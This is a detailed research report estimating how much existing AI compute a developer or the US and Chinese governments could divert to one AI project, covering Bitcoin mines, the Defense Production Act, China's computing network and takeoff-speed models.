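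Most mines need substantial work before they can run AI. *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* (Miller, 2026) describes HIVE's plan for its 32-megawatt mine in Boden, which includes liquid cooling and an upgrade to Tier III, a reliability standard that lets technicians repair any part of the power or cooling system without switching off the computers. Bitcoin miners can do without this standard because they lose only the income from the machine that stops, whereas in AI training a stopped machine would hold up the others. HIVE plans to install about 2,000 GPUs in Boden. Even at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the servers, they would use only an eighth of the site's power.

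Newer mines may need fewer changes to their electrical systems. Hut 8, another mining company, says its 205-megawatt Vega site can deliver 180 kilowatts to each rack and that Nvidia's Blackwell systems need 120. But AI servers also need fast networks and usually backup power. When Hut 8 launched an AI service with 1,000 H100s, it put them in a Tier III data center in Chicago.

A converted site saves time only if the chips arrive soon enough to use it. Suppose a developer needs 18 months to prepare a new site, 12 months to get its chips and 2 months to install them. Because it can prepare the site while it waits for the chips, the total is 20 months. If it can convert a mine in 8 months instead, the total falls to 14 months. The developer saves 6 months rather than 10 because it still has to wait for the chips, so a faster conversion would save no more time.

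### What Bitcoin's $30 billion could buy

Epoch AI estimates Bitcoin's infrastructure at $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt. Such a site could perform a training run of about 3×10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used for Grok 4.

The $30 billion estimate is based on figures that IREN, a mining company, gave investors in November 2024. IREN measured its costs per exahash, which is a billion billion guesses per second. Bitcoin's network runs at about 943 exahashes per second, so its total breaks down like this:

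| | Per exahash per second | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Mining machines | $18.9 million | $17.8 billion |
| Sites and electrical equipment | $11.3 million | $10.6 billion |
| Power needed | 15 megawatts | 14 gigawatts |

These are the costs of building the network new with efficient machines. Much of the actual equipment is older and would sell for less. The machines, which account for more than 60% of the total, are useless for AI, and the sites are useful only after conversion. Bitcoin's network therefore holds practically no AI compute, and the $30 billion indicates only how much capital a decentralized network can attract.

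An AI network might struggle to attract as much computing power as cryptocurrencies have. Bitcoin automatically pays its miners in coins they can sell at once, while an AI network would need income from its models or investors willing to wait for it. Ethereum's example suggests how large the payments would have to be. Its miners were earning about $20 million a day shortly before the Merge, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022). Even if their cards had equaled 570,000 H100s, that would be about $1.46 per H100 per hour. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.34 to rent much better-connected chips in 2025.

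Bitcoin miners' most valuable asset for AI is their electricity. The 14 gigawatts in the table are more than twice what OpenAI was expected to reach by the end of 2026. Sites with that much power could run about 13 to 14 million H100e, roughly as many as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The miners' true total is probably higher than 14 gigawatts because older mining machines are less efficient.

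Filling Bitcoin mines with AI chips would cost far more than building the mines did. A mine's infrastructure costs $750,000 per megawatt, according to IREN's figures, while Epoch AI's comparison implies about $30 million per megawatt for a complete AI site, including its chips. At that price, 14 gigawatts would cost around $420 billion. Many mines are also too small, too remote or too poorly connected to be worth converting. Even if developers could use them all, they would have to wait for factories to make chips equivalent to another 13 million H100s.

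## Governments pooling a country's chips: the United States and China

A developer can offer money for other people's chips but can't force miners, cloud companies or rivals to give them up. A government has more power over the owners and can draw on every chip in the country. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the same shares apply to the 31 to 42 million H100e projected to be running worldwide at the end of 2026, the United States will have about 22 to 30 million and China 3 to 4 million.

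No government is known to have pooled AI chips on anything like this scale. The closest precedent, from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, was much smaller.

### The COVID-19 computing consortium

In March 2020, American government agencies, companies and universities agreed to share their supercomputers with researchers studying the coronavirus. According to *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), IBM began discussing ways to help on March 11 and took its plan to the White House on March 17. The president announced the consortium on March 22. A research team submitted the first proposal on March 24, and the first project started two days later.

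At launch, the members offered 16 systems with 34,000 GPUs and a combined speed of more than 330 petaflops, or 3.3×10¹⁷ operations per second (insideHPC, 2020). Within several months, the consortium had 43 members and over 600 petaflops. Supercomputer speeds are normally measured in 64-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform up to 67 trillion operations per second. By that measure, the whole consortium equaled about 9,000 H100s, or 3% of Colossus 1.

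The organizers saved time by using an existing system. The National Science Foundation had a program that handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year, and its staff set up an application process for the consortium in a few days. The members also accepted a simple statement instead of signing formal agreements with each other. Under it, they would provide machines and expertise for free, at their own risk, and would not try to restrict one another.

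Joining was easy partly because no member had to give up control of a machine. Researchers applied for computing time, reviewers judged the proposals, and a committee matched each approved project with a suitable system. The consortium supported over 115 projects, from searching for drugs to modeling airflow through a ventilator shared by two patients. The projects were separate jobs, like Folding@home's work units, so the systems didn't have to work together.

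The 600 petaflops were the full speed of the systems that researchers could apply to use, so members actually diverted less computing than that. The consortium had no common accounting system to measure how much. Brase and colleagues also regret that it could only support work that researchers would publish, which excluded companies' confidential research on treatments. A national AI project would almost certainly involve trade secrets, so its members would need the kind of agreements that the consortium skipped.

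Brase and colleagues support a permanent *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, in which owners of computers would agree on terms and payment before a crisis and take part in regular exercises. They compare it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the government in advance.

A reserve for AI would depend on companies far more than the consortium did. In 2020 the Department of Energy operated the world's two most powerful supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, finds that companies' share of total performance rose rapidly while the share held by governments and universities fell. Companies now own the largest pools of AI chips and have paying customers for them, so they might not volunteer their chips.

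### What American law allows

If companies refused, the American government would probably turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that Title I of the law lets the president require businesses to accept national defense contracts and fulfill them before other orders. Title I also lets the president allocate scarce materials and services.

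With a priority contract, the government could require a cloud company to serve it before other customers. For example, it could order 500,000 H100e of capacity from Amazon. With an allocation order, it could go further and dictate how cloud companies divide their chips among users.

The government has not tested either power on a large fleet of AI chips already in use. A court might have to decide whether Title I covers capacity that another customer is using, and whether training a general-purpose AI model counts as national defense. A Lawfare analysis of how the law might apply to Anthropic points out that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the Act would be a more effective tool for AI if Congress updated it.

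The government can't use the Act to seize chips outright. The original law let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The president can't easily act without such a law either, because in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without Congress's authorization. Seizing chips would therefore probably require new legislation.

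The government has become more willing to use the Act. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic drop limits on how the military could use Claude. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the steps unprecedented and warned of a massive legal fight. The Energy Department also used the Act that year in an order about a privately owned oil pipeline in California (Roosevelt Institute, 2026). In April, President Trump invoked it to support energy infrastructure, including data centers (Sheridan Express, *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers*, 2026). The April action could speed up construction, but it doesn't move existing chips to a new user.

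The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gives September 30, 2026, as the next expiry date for most of the Act's powers. During a lapse, agencies can't award new priority contracts, although they can arguably place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

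A bill in Congress would extend the Act by five years but limit how long the president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The limit would be one year, plus up to 180 days if national defense required it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If courts applied this limit to computing power, the government could ration chips for at most about 18 months.

### What the government would have to pay

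The US government would have to pay for the chips it used. Under the rules for priority orders, a supplier can refuse a buyer that won't meet its usual prices and terms. If the government took property outright, the Constitution would require "just compensation", which normally means market value.

Five million H100e would cost $29 billion to $99 billion for six months at $1.34 to $4.50 per H100e-hour, the range of rental prices in Meta's 2025 contracts and Google's deal with SpaceX. The United States could afford this, but Congress would probably have to approve the money.

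Customers who lost their computing power might receive no compensation. In 1923 the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a company that had lost its steel because the government took the supplier's whole output. The Defense Production Act also protects suppliers from damages if they break other contracts to obey an order. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists this protection among the provisions that don't expire with the rest of the Act. A cloud company could therefore obey without compensating the startups and other businesses it cut off, leaving them to bear much of the cost of the diversion.

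### How large a national project could become

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, published by Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what the United States could achieve if it made AI a national project. They assume that the government combines private computing power and spends as large a share of national income as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, which at their peaks cost the equivalent of $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. They neither recommend such a project nor predict that it will happen.

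They conclude that the project could have 27 million H100e and complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of schedule. At 40% utilization, 27 million H100e would perform about 1.9×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which is close to their estimate.

Most of that computing power would come from future chip purchases. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware in the United States at about $99 billion in mid-2025 and expected purchases to average $230 billion a year. Three years of purchases would cost $690 billion, so existing chips would make up only about an eighth of the total value.

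They estimate separately how much the project would gain from combining existing chips:

| What the project does | Result | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Combines computing power in one organization | 4 to 5 times as much as the largest existing project | About 1 year |
| Also buys new chips at the assumed rate | 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 | About 2 years |

The one-year figure is consistent with the formula for years of build-out, which gives 12 to 14 months for a four- to fivefold gain at fourfold annual growth. The gain may be slightly smaller now because the leading developers' compute has grown faster than the country's total. OpenAI could finish 2026 with about 7 million H100e. Giving it every AI chip in the United States would then multiply its compute by 3.1 to 4.3, equivalent to 10 to 13 months of build-out.

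American companies are also building faster than Berg and Ho expected. If 22 to 30 million H100e are running in the country at the end of 2026, the industry will have reached roughly the size of their project a year early and without a national program. But many companies own these chips and use them for different things.

A project of this size would struggle to use all its chips for one training run. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is about ten times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected a three-month run to become inefficient. The chips are also spread over distant sites, and they differ in type because Google and Amazon have their own designs alongside Nvidia's.

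Berg and Ho estimate that putting all 27 million H100e in one place would require 7.4 gigawatts. This is probably too low, because they appear to assume that a chip at 40% utilization draws only 40% of its full power. A chip that is waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. Without that assumption, their method gives about 18 gigawatts. They suggest that the government could requisition nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act, but Congress let the Act's general requisition authority lapse decades ago. Leaving the chips where they are would avoid this problem, because they already have power there.

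Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could both motivate a national project and cut off its supply of new chips. The government would then have to rely on existing chips. China would face a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply chain.

A large pool would also take time to use well, because researchers test new methods in a series of larger and larger runs and can't do them all at once.

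### How AI 2027 imagines it

In the AI 2027 scenario, both governments concentrate computing power. In one of its two endings, the American president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the trailing companies' compute to the leading developer. The leader's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. Building new capacity would take about eight months to produce the same 2.5-fold increase, assuming fourfold annual growth. The scenario is speculative and is not evidence that courts would allow such an order or that companies could carry it out quickly.

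Dean forecasts that China will hold a steady share of about 12% of the world's AI compute, and that its government will gradually bring this compute into a single national effort. His figures imply a world total of about 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, so China would have about 12 million. Even if China pooled all of it, it would have less than any one of the two or three largest American developers, which he expects to have 15 to 20 million each.

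Epoch AI's estimate that about 10% of AI compute has gone to China is close to Dean's 12%. The bigger uncertainty is whether China can pool its chips. It has started work on a national computing network, but so far mainly to sell unused capacity.

### Idle data centers in China

Chinese local governments supported thousands of data centers during a three-year building boom, but many then failed to find enough customers. In July 2025, Reuters reported that the state planning agency was assessing the whole sector and that the government wanted to sell the surplus computing power through a state-run cloud service (Malay Mail, 2025). According to a version of the story reposted by Low (2025), developers had canceled more than 100 planned data centers and utilization was 20% to 30%.

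These percentages appear to describe how much of a data center's capacity customers use, not how efficiently the chips run. At 25%, three quarters of the capacity would be available without displacing existing customers. But the figure comes from a news report published before the state planner had finished its own assessment, and it is unclear how many AI chips it covers. It therefore doesn't show that three quarters of all China's AI chips are idle.

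Some Chinese data centers are much fuller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an estimate for one of Huawei's largest AI sites, uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding area in Inner Mongolia. A full rack can hold chips that do little work, so this doesn't directly contradict the lower figure, but it suggests that empty space is concentrated in weaker projects rather than spread evenly across the country.

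Many centers are in western China because of a national program called *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, which encourages companies to process data from the crowded eastern cities there. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023, a year into the program, China had 633 large data centers and 60 AI computing centers. Local officials could attract investment by supporting such projects even when no customers were ready to use them.

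### Progress on a national network

On May 30, 2025, China's industry ministry published its plan for connecting these centers. According to Gong (2025), in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*, the ministry wanted common standards, a way to identify available computing resources, and rules for linking different systems by 2026. National, regional and industry platforms would then help users find capacity from any provider. The ministry was also working with China's three state telecommunications companies on the connections.

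Chen Yili, an official at a government research academy, described a highly centralized system in which "everything will be handed over to our cloud", according to TechRadar. If it worked that way, officials could send jobs to unused chips without negotiating with each data center.

By mid-2026 the network had become part of China's wider economic planning. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the country's new five-year plan repeatedly mentions "computing power", while the previous plan mentioned building data centers. The new plan also ties computing more closely to the electricity system, which could help use surplus renewable power. In June 2026, the head of a working group on standards for the network said that training large models could wait while urgent tasks, such as remote surgery, went first.

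This is progress in planning, but it doesn't show how much computing power the network can deliver. Users might be able to rent a few idle servers through it long before officials can combine 100,000 chips for one project. The published plans and statements don't include a count of the AI chips that the government could reassign today.

### Why spare chips are hard to combine

Chinese data centers use a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which programs control through different software, Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* notes the problem of running both in one cloud service. A network can send each customer's job to a suitable machine, but this doesn't let machines with different chips share one job efficiently.

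Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 fast chips and 10,000 chips that are half as fast, and gives each chip the same amount of work. The fast chips have to wait for the slow ones after every batch, so the system runs at two thirds of its combined speed. The developer can recover much of the lost speed by giving the slow chips less work, but this requires software that divides the job well and runs reliably on both types.

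The software for Chinese chips makes this harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers could still use domestic chips at a higher cost.

Distance from users matters less for training than for services that must respond immediately. A large western data center can train models well even if it is too far from users for financial trading or games. Hundreds of small centers with weak connections are much less useful for training.

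Some of China's best chips may also be hard to include in a public network. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Owners may not want to list these chips in a national register, since that could expose their suppliers to American investigators.

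### How much computing power China has

Estimates for China differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites an official speech that gives China 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute, but doesn't explain the precision. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic, the estimates compare as follows:

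| What the estimate covers | H100e, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Legally bought chips of Chinese companies | About 1 million |
| Total in China implied by the smuggling estimate | About 2 million |
| Smuggled chips and foreign cloud included | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) |
| Figure from the official speech | About 1.6 million |

Beijing can't take control of the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and a foreign government might cut off access to them during a crisis. Beijing also doesn't own most of the chips inside China. The Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers companies based in the country and does not imply government ownership.

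China is far behind the United States in the size of individual sites. Huawei's Horinger data center had an estimated 81,000 H100e in November 2026, about 7% as much computing power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger site, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100e. ByteDance may be using that site.

Huawei opened its first AI building at Horinger in June 2025, about 20 months after clearing the land. That building provided the equivalent of only 19,000 H100 chips. Two more buildings raised the total to 81,000 by August 2026.

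Horinger also needs a lot of power for the computing it provides. It has 170 megawatts and gets about 480 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the 7% comparison implies about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. China may have plenty of electricity in Inner Mongolia, but that can't make up for a shortage of efficient chips.

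### What each government could gather in six months

The United States has a large stock of chips, but private companies own most of it and already have work for it. China has a much smaller stock, some of it idle, and a government that can put more direct pressure on owners. The following ranges show how much each could plausibly assign to one AI project within six months, starting from the end of 2026:

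| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running at the start (H100e) | 22 to 30 million | 3 to 4 million |
| Low estimate for the pool | 1 million | 0.2 million |
| High estimate for the pool | 8 million | 2 million |
| High estimate compared with OpenAI's projected fleet | 1.1x | 0.3x |

The low estimates assume that each government gets about 5% of the chips in its country. In the United States, this could happen if a few cloud companies accepted priority contracts while others went to court. The handover could be quick, since Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in one to two months. In China, the government could reach 5% if it used the network to find a modest number of idle chips modern enough to use.

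The high American estimate assumes that the five leading developers pool all their R&D compute but keep serving users. They had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would become 16 million if their fleets grew as fast as the world's stock. The estimate is half of that, or 8 million. The high Chinese estimate assumes that Beijing orders companies such as ByteDance to hand over chips and gets half of the country's total. Beijing would need far more than the idle local data centers to reach that.

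The sizes of the two stocks are estimates, and the shares that governments could collect are mostly guesses. The COVID-19 consortium doesn't help in estimating those shares, because it asked for volunteers and left owners in control. The actual pools could be several times smaller or larger than these ranges suggest. The figures also count chips at their peak speed, so they would overstate China's usable computing power more if its pool contained many small groups of incompatible chips.

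The American government might get as much from new chips as from existing ones. At 2.6-fold annual growth, companies in the United States would add about 14 to 18 million H100e during the same six months. The government could use priority contracts to take about half of these deliveries, or 8 million H100e, without stopping any work already running. China has less new hardware to redirect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so the Chinese government would have to rely more on imports and on chips that its companies already use.

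## How much of the delay from hardware lead times diversion removes

The time that diversion saves depends on where the chips come from. The table compares the sources using OpenAI at the end of 2025 as the starting point, when it had about 1.74 million H100e and used half of them, or 870,000, for R&D. For each source, the table gives the largest gain that seems plausible, then how many months of build-out at fourfold annual growth would produce the same gain. The row for Google and Meta refers to their own laboratories, since OpenAI has no parent company to draw on.

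| Source of chips | Gain in R&D compute | Time to use | Usable share | Main cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, moved to one training run | None overall, 3x for the run (10 months) | Days | Nearly all | Research stops | Nobody outside |
| Chips that serve users | 2x (6 months) | Days to weeks | All for generating text, fewer for pretraining | $3.4 to $4.2 billion of revenue a quarter | Nobody outside, though business customers have contracts |
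| Google's or Meta's other businesses | 1.8x to 2.2x of the laboratory's total (5 to 7 months) | Days for internal tools, years for some cloud contracts | Most at Google, less certain at Meta | Advertising and cloud revenue | The parent company, cloud customers |
| A lease the size of Colossus 1 | 1.3x (3 months) | 1 to 2 months | Nearly all | Up to three times the usual rent | The owner, often a competitor |
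| Home computers | 1.03x (9 days) | Weeks | About 1% of suitable cards | Payments to owners | Each owner |
| Ethereum's old mining cards | 1.1x (under a month) | Months | 5% to 15% | Buying and rehousing the cards | Each owner |
| A government pool | 3.5x (11 months) | Up to 6 months | Less where chips and sites differ | $13 to $43 billion in rent for six months | Courts and perhaps Congress |

The times for reassigning OpenAI's own chips are guesses, because the company hasn't said how long this takes. The government pool combines the R&D compute of the five leading American developers but excludes the compute that serves their users.

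A developer's fastest option is to reassign its own chips, which requires no one else's permission but adds at most about half a year's growth to its R&D compute. To gain more, it needs chips that other companies are using. Home computers and old mining cards add very little, and using Bitcoin mines can shorten only the wait for electricity.

### Adding the sources without counting chips twice

The gains in the table can't simply be multiplied together. Moving experiments into one training run makes that run larger but leaves total R&D compute unchanged. Leases, parent companies and government pools draw on the same chips. A chip that Google rents to Anthropic is part of Google's fleet, Anthropic's compute and any American national pool, but it can do only one job at a time.

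To avoid double counting, the next table adds up all the chips that would end up doing R&D and divides by the 870,000 H100e that OpenAI started with. It uses Epoch AI's reference figure of 16 million H100e for the world's running chips at the end of 2025.

| Chips used for OpenAI's R&D | H100e | Gain | Months of build-out at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current R&D, free users' chips and one lease | 1.6 million | 1.8x | 5 |
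| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.74 million | 2x | 6 |
| Whole fleet and one lease | 2.0 million | 2.3x | 7 |
| R&D compute of the five leading developers | 3.1 million | 3.5x | 11 |
| 26% of the world's chips | 4.2 million | 4.8x | 14 |
| 40% of the world's chips | 6.4 million | 7.3x | 17 |
| All of the world's chips | 16 million | 18x | 25 |

Without a government's help, OpenAI could therefore gain five to seven months. The last row is an upper limit that nobody could reach, since reaching it would mean switching off every other use of AI in the world. Its figure is higher than the 17 to 19 months given earlier for the whole stock because only half of OpenAI's fleet was doing R&D at the start.

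The 40% row is also extreme. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's running chips. To reach 40%, OpenAI would need slightly more than all of these chips, and none of the five could keep serving users.

These gains assume that the added chips work as well as OpenAI's own. If OpenAI held 40% of the stock but the 4.7 million H100e from other companies were half as efficient, the gain would fall to 4.7x, or 13 months. The size of the stock matters less. If only 12 million H100e were running, 40% of them would give a gain of 5.5x, or 15 months.

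### Could one developer get 10% to 40% of the supply?

The 40% figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis of how large training runs could become by 2030. It assumes that one developer could use about 10% to 40% of the available AI chips, or of the power for them, in a single run.

Epoch AI based the range on who owned AI chips at the beginning of 2024. Google had the most, with 400,000 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million, or about a third. Epoch AI then assumed that a company would use 80% of its chips for training. This share follows if training compute grows fourfold a year and last year's models need as much compute to serve as they took to train, since serving then uses a quarter as much compute as training. A third times 80% gives 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%. The summary of the analysis rounds the lower end down to 10%.

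Newer data make these shares look high. Google owns far more chips than DeepMind uses, and DeepMind had only about 10% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 11% and used half of them for R&D, so its R&D used just over 5% of the world's running chips. To reach even 10%, OpenAI would have had to move most of the chips serving users to R&D.

The range describes what a leading company might have by 2030, after years of buying and renting. A company that wanted 40% now would have to persuade the current owners to let it use their chips. Since five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, no developer could reach 40% without chips from at least one of them.

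### If build-out is slower

All the estimates in months so far assume that OpenAI's compute would have grown fourfold a year anyway. The next table shows how many months the same gains equal at slower growth rates. The lowest rate, 2.25x a year, is Dean's forecast for how fast the world's AI compute will grow between March 2025 and December 2027.

| Gain in R&D compute | 4x a year | 3x a year | 2.6x a year | 2.25x a year |
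|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI's whole fleet) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 3.5x (R&D of five developers) | 11 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| 7.3x (40% of the world's chips) | 17 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
| 18x (all of the world's chips) | 25 | 32 | 37 | 43 |

OpenAI's plans suggest that its computing power will grow between 3x and 4x a year. The company expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that number is 12, which Epoch AI uses as an example, power would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If chips also keep becoming more efficient at the recent pace, computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

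Growth could also slow across the whole industry. Epoch AI finds some evidence that the capacity of newly sold chips has been growing more slowly since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations.

### Where the argument for slack goes wrong

The reassuring argument about hardware delays has four steps:

1. Rapid AI progress needs much more compute.
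2. New compute takes years to build.
3. So a developer needs years to get much more compute.
4. So governments and rivals have years to notice and respond.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. A developer can get more compute without building any, as Anthropic did when it leased Colossus 1. The argument works only if chips can't be moved from other uses, but companies routinely move them.

However, diversion can replace new hardware only for a while. To increase its R&D compute tenfold from its level at the end of 2025, OpenAI would need 8.7 million H100e, over half of the world's running chips. Another tenfold increase would take 87 million, more than five times as many as existed. A takeoff that required a hundred times more compute would still have to wait for factories to make more chips.

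The next table shows how long OpenAI would wait to increase its R&D compute by different amounts. In the column with diversion, OpenAI doubles its R&D compute by reassigning the chips it uses to serve its models. For larger increases, it also spends six months assembling a pool of 40% of the world's chips and keeps that share as the world's stock triples each year.

| Increase in R&D compute | Wait at 4x a year | Wait with diversion | Time saved |
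|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 months | Under 1 month | Over 5 months |
| 10x | 20 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 100x | 40 months | 29 months | 11 months |
| 1,000x | 60 months | 54 months | 6 months |

Diversion removes nearly all of the wait for a doubling of a developer's computing power but only about a tenth of the wait for a thousandfold increase. The time saved shrinks for larger increases because a developer with a fixed share of the world's chips can grow only as fast as the total. Without the diverted chips, OpenAI would have kept growing faster than that total by raising its share each year.

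The pool in this example is also far larger than any company or government is likely to assemble. By diverting only its own fleet, OpenAI would stay about six months ahead of schedule for as long as it served no users, but it would lose the customers whose payments help finance new chips.

Step 1 is open to doubt too, because a software-only takeoff would leave little slack even if no company diverted anything.

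### Why longer lead times may not slow training runs at first

Epoch AI argues that lead times will become a bigger obstacle as AI companies grow. A company that needs a few hundred chips can rent them at once, but one that wants to invest hundreds of billions of dollars needs new factories. It estimates the delays like this:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
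| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors could try to save time by paying for several increases at once, but Epoch AI expects them to wait to see whether each increase earns money before financing the next. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between investments. If the mid-2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With the additional delays, Epoch AI expects OpenAI to reach that amount around 2035.

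The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI says each tenfold increase might add only four months, and companies sometimes build much faster than usual. For example, SpaceXAI completed the first part of Colossus in 122 days.

This slowdown applies to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI expects that developers could still keep making their training runs five times larger each year for another one or two years by giving them a larger share of that total. It assumes that total compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, so the share would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. A three-month run like GPT-4.5 took roughly 23% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, by the spending estimate given earlier. At that rate, the share would rise from 23% to 100% in less than two years.

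The expected slowdown had not reached OpenAI by 2026. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If lead times later slow the growth of its compute, each diverted chip will save it more time. But if training runs already use a larger share of its compute by then, it will have fewer chips left to divert.

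### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, a researcher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included this kind of reallocation in a detailed model of how fast AI might advance. He presented a draft in March 2023, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His *Takeoff speeds report* splits spending on the largest training run into two parts:

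spending on the largest run = world spending on computing × share that goes to the largest run

Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" at some point to how much money advanced AI could make. Spending on computing would then grow as fast as chip makers could expand, which he estimated at about 25% a year. He compared this rate with TSMC's past growth, the time it takes to build a factory and the growth of weapons production in the Second World War.

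The share that goes to the largest run can rise much faster. Davidson guessed that it might increase tenfold in about two years, but he could also imagine a hundredfold increase in one year or a tenfold increase in four. Assuming somewhat slower growth in the share than his main guess, he concluded that spending on the largest run would first grow about 2.6-fold a year. Once the share reached its limit, growth would fall to the 25% a year that factories allow. Diversion therefore speeds up a takeoff early on, until the limited number of chips in the world slows it down.

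Davidson put the realistic limit for one training run at 10% of what the world's chips can calculate in a year, which a run could reach by using 30% of the chips for four months. In 2022, the largest known run was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than this limit. He expected the gap to shrink to 10 to 100 times by 2030, because training runs were growing faster than the world's stock of chips.

The gap has shrunk. The 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 would perform about 4×10²⁹ FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. Ten percent of that is 4×10²⁸ FLOP, about 80 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run. The true gap may be smaller, since developers don't publish the size of every run. A single run can grow by a larger factor than a developer's total R&D compute because it starts as a small share of that total.

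Davidson was too cautious about how fast the industry could expand, at least so far. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. His 25% figure is for a later period, when AI already uses much of the world's chip production, so it could still prove right.

He also points out that developers can make a sudden jump less likely by using up this reserve early. If training runs already use most of the available chips when AI becomes very capable, few are left for a sudden increase. But large runs now could convince investors and governments of AI's potential sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

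### How much capability the extra compute buys

Even a large increase in compute may improve AI only a little. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of economic tasks to training AI that can do all of them. His median estimate for this increase, which he calls the *difficulty gap*, is 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold.

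The table compares his three cases with two diversions. Doubling R&D compute adds 0.3 orders of magnitude, and multiplying it by 7.3 adds 0.87. Both figures apply only if the developer puts the whole gain into training.

| Davidson's case | Difficulty gap (factors of ten) | Time to cross it | Covered by a 2x gain | Covered by a 7.3x gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 6 months | 30% | 87% |
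| Median | 3.5 | 3 years | 9% | 25% |
| Conservative | 8 | 16 years | 4% | 11% |

If the gap is narrow, a large pool of diverted computing power could close most of it. In the median case, the pool would close a quarter of the gap, and OpenAI's own serving chips would close less than a tenth. The estimated times already include some growth in the share of chips used for training, so diversion would shorten them by less than these fractions.

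Evidence from existing AI systems is just as mixed. Davidson notes that 100 times more training compute has raised language models' scores on large collections of tests by about 10% to 40%. On that trend, a 7.3-fold increase would raise them by 4% to 17%. Compute has made a bigger difference in the board game Go. Each doubling raised the AlphaGo program's Elo rating, which is based on game results, by 300 to 700 points. A 7.3-fold increase would add about 900 to 2,000 points, a third to nearly three quarters of the distance from an intermediate amateur to the world's best player. Go is a single game with clear rules, so language models are probably a better guide to most economic tasks.

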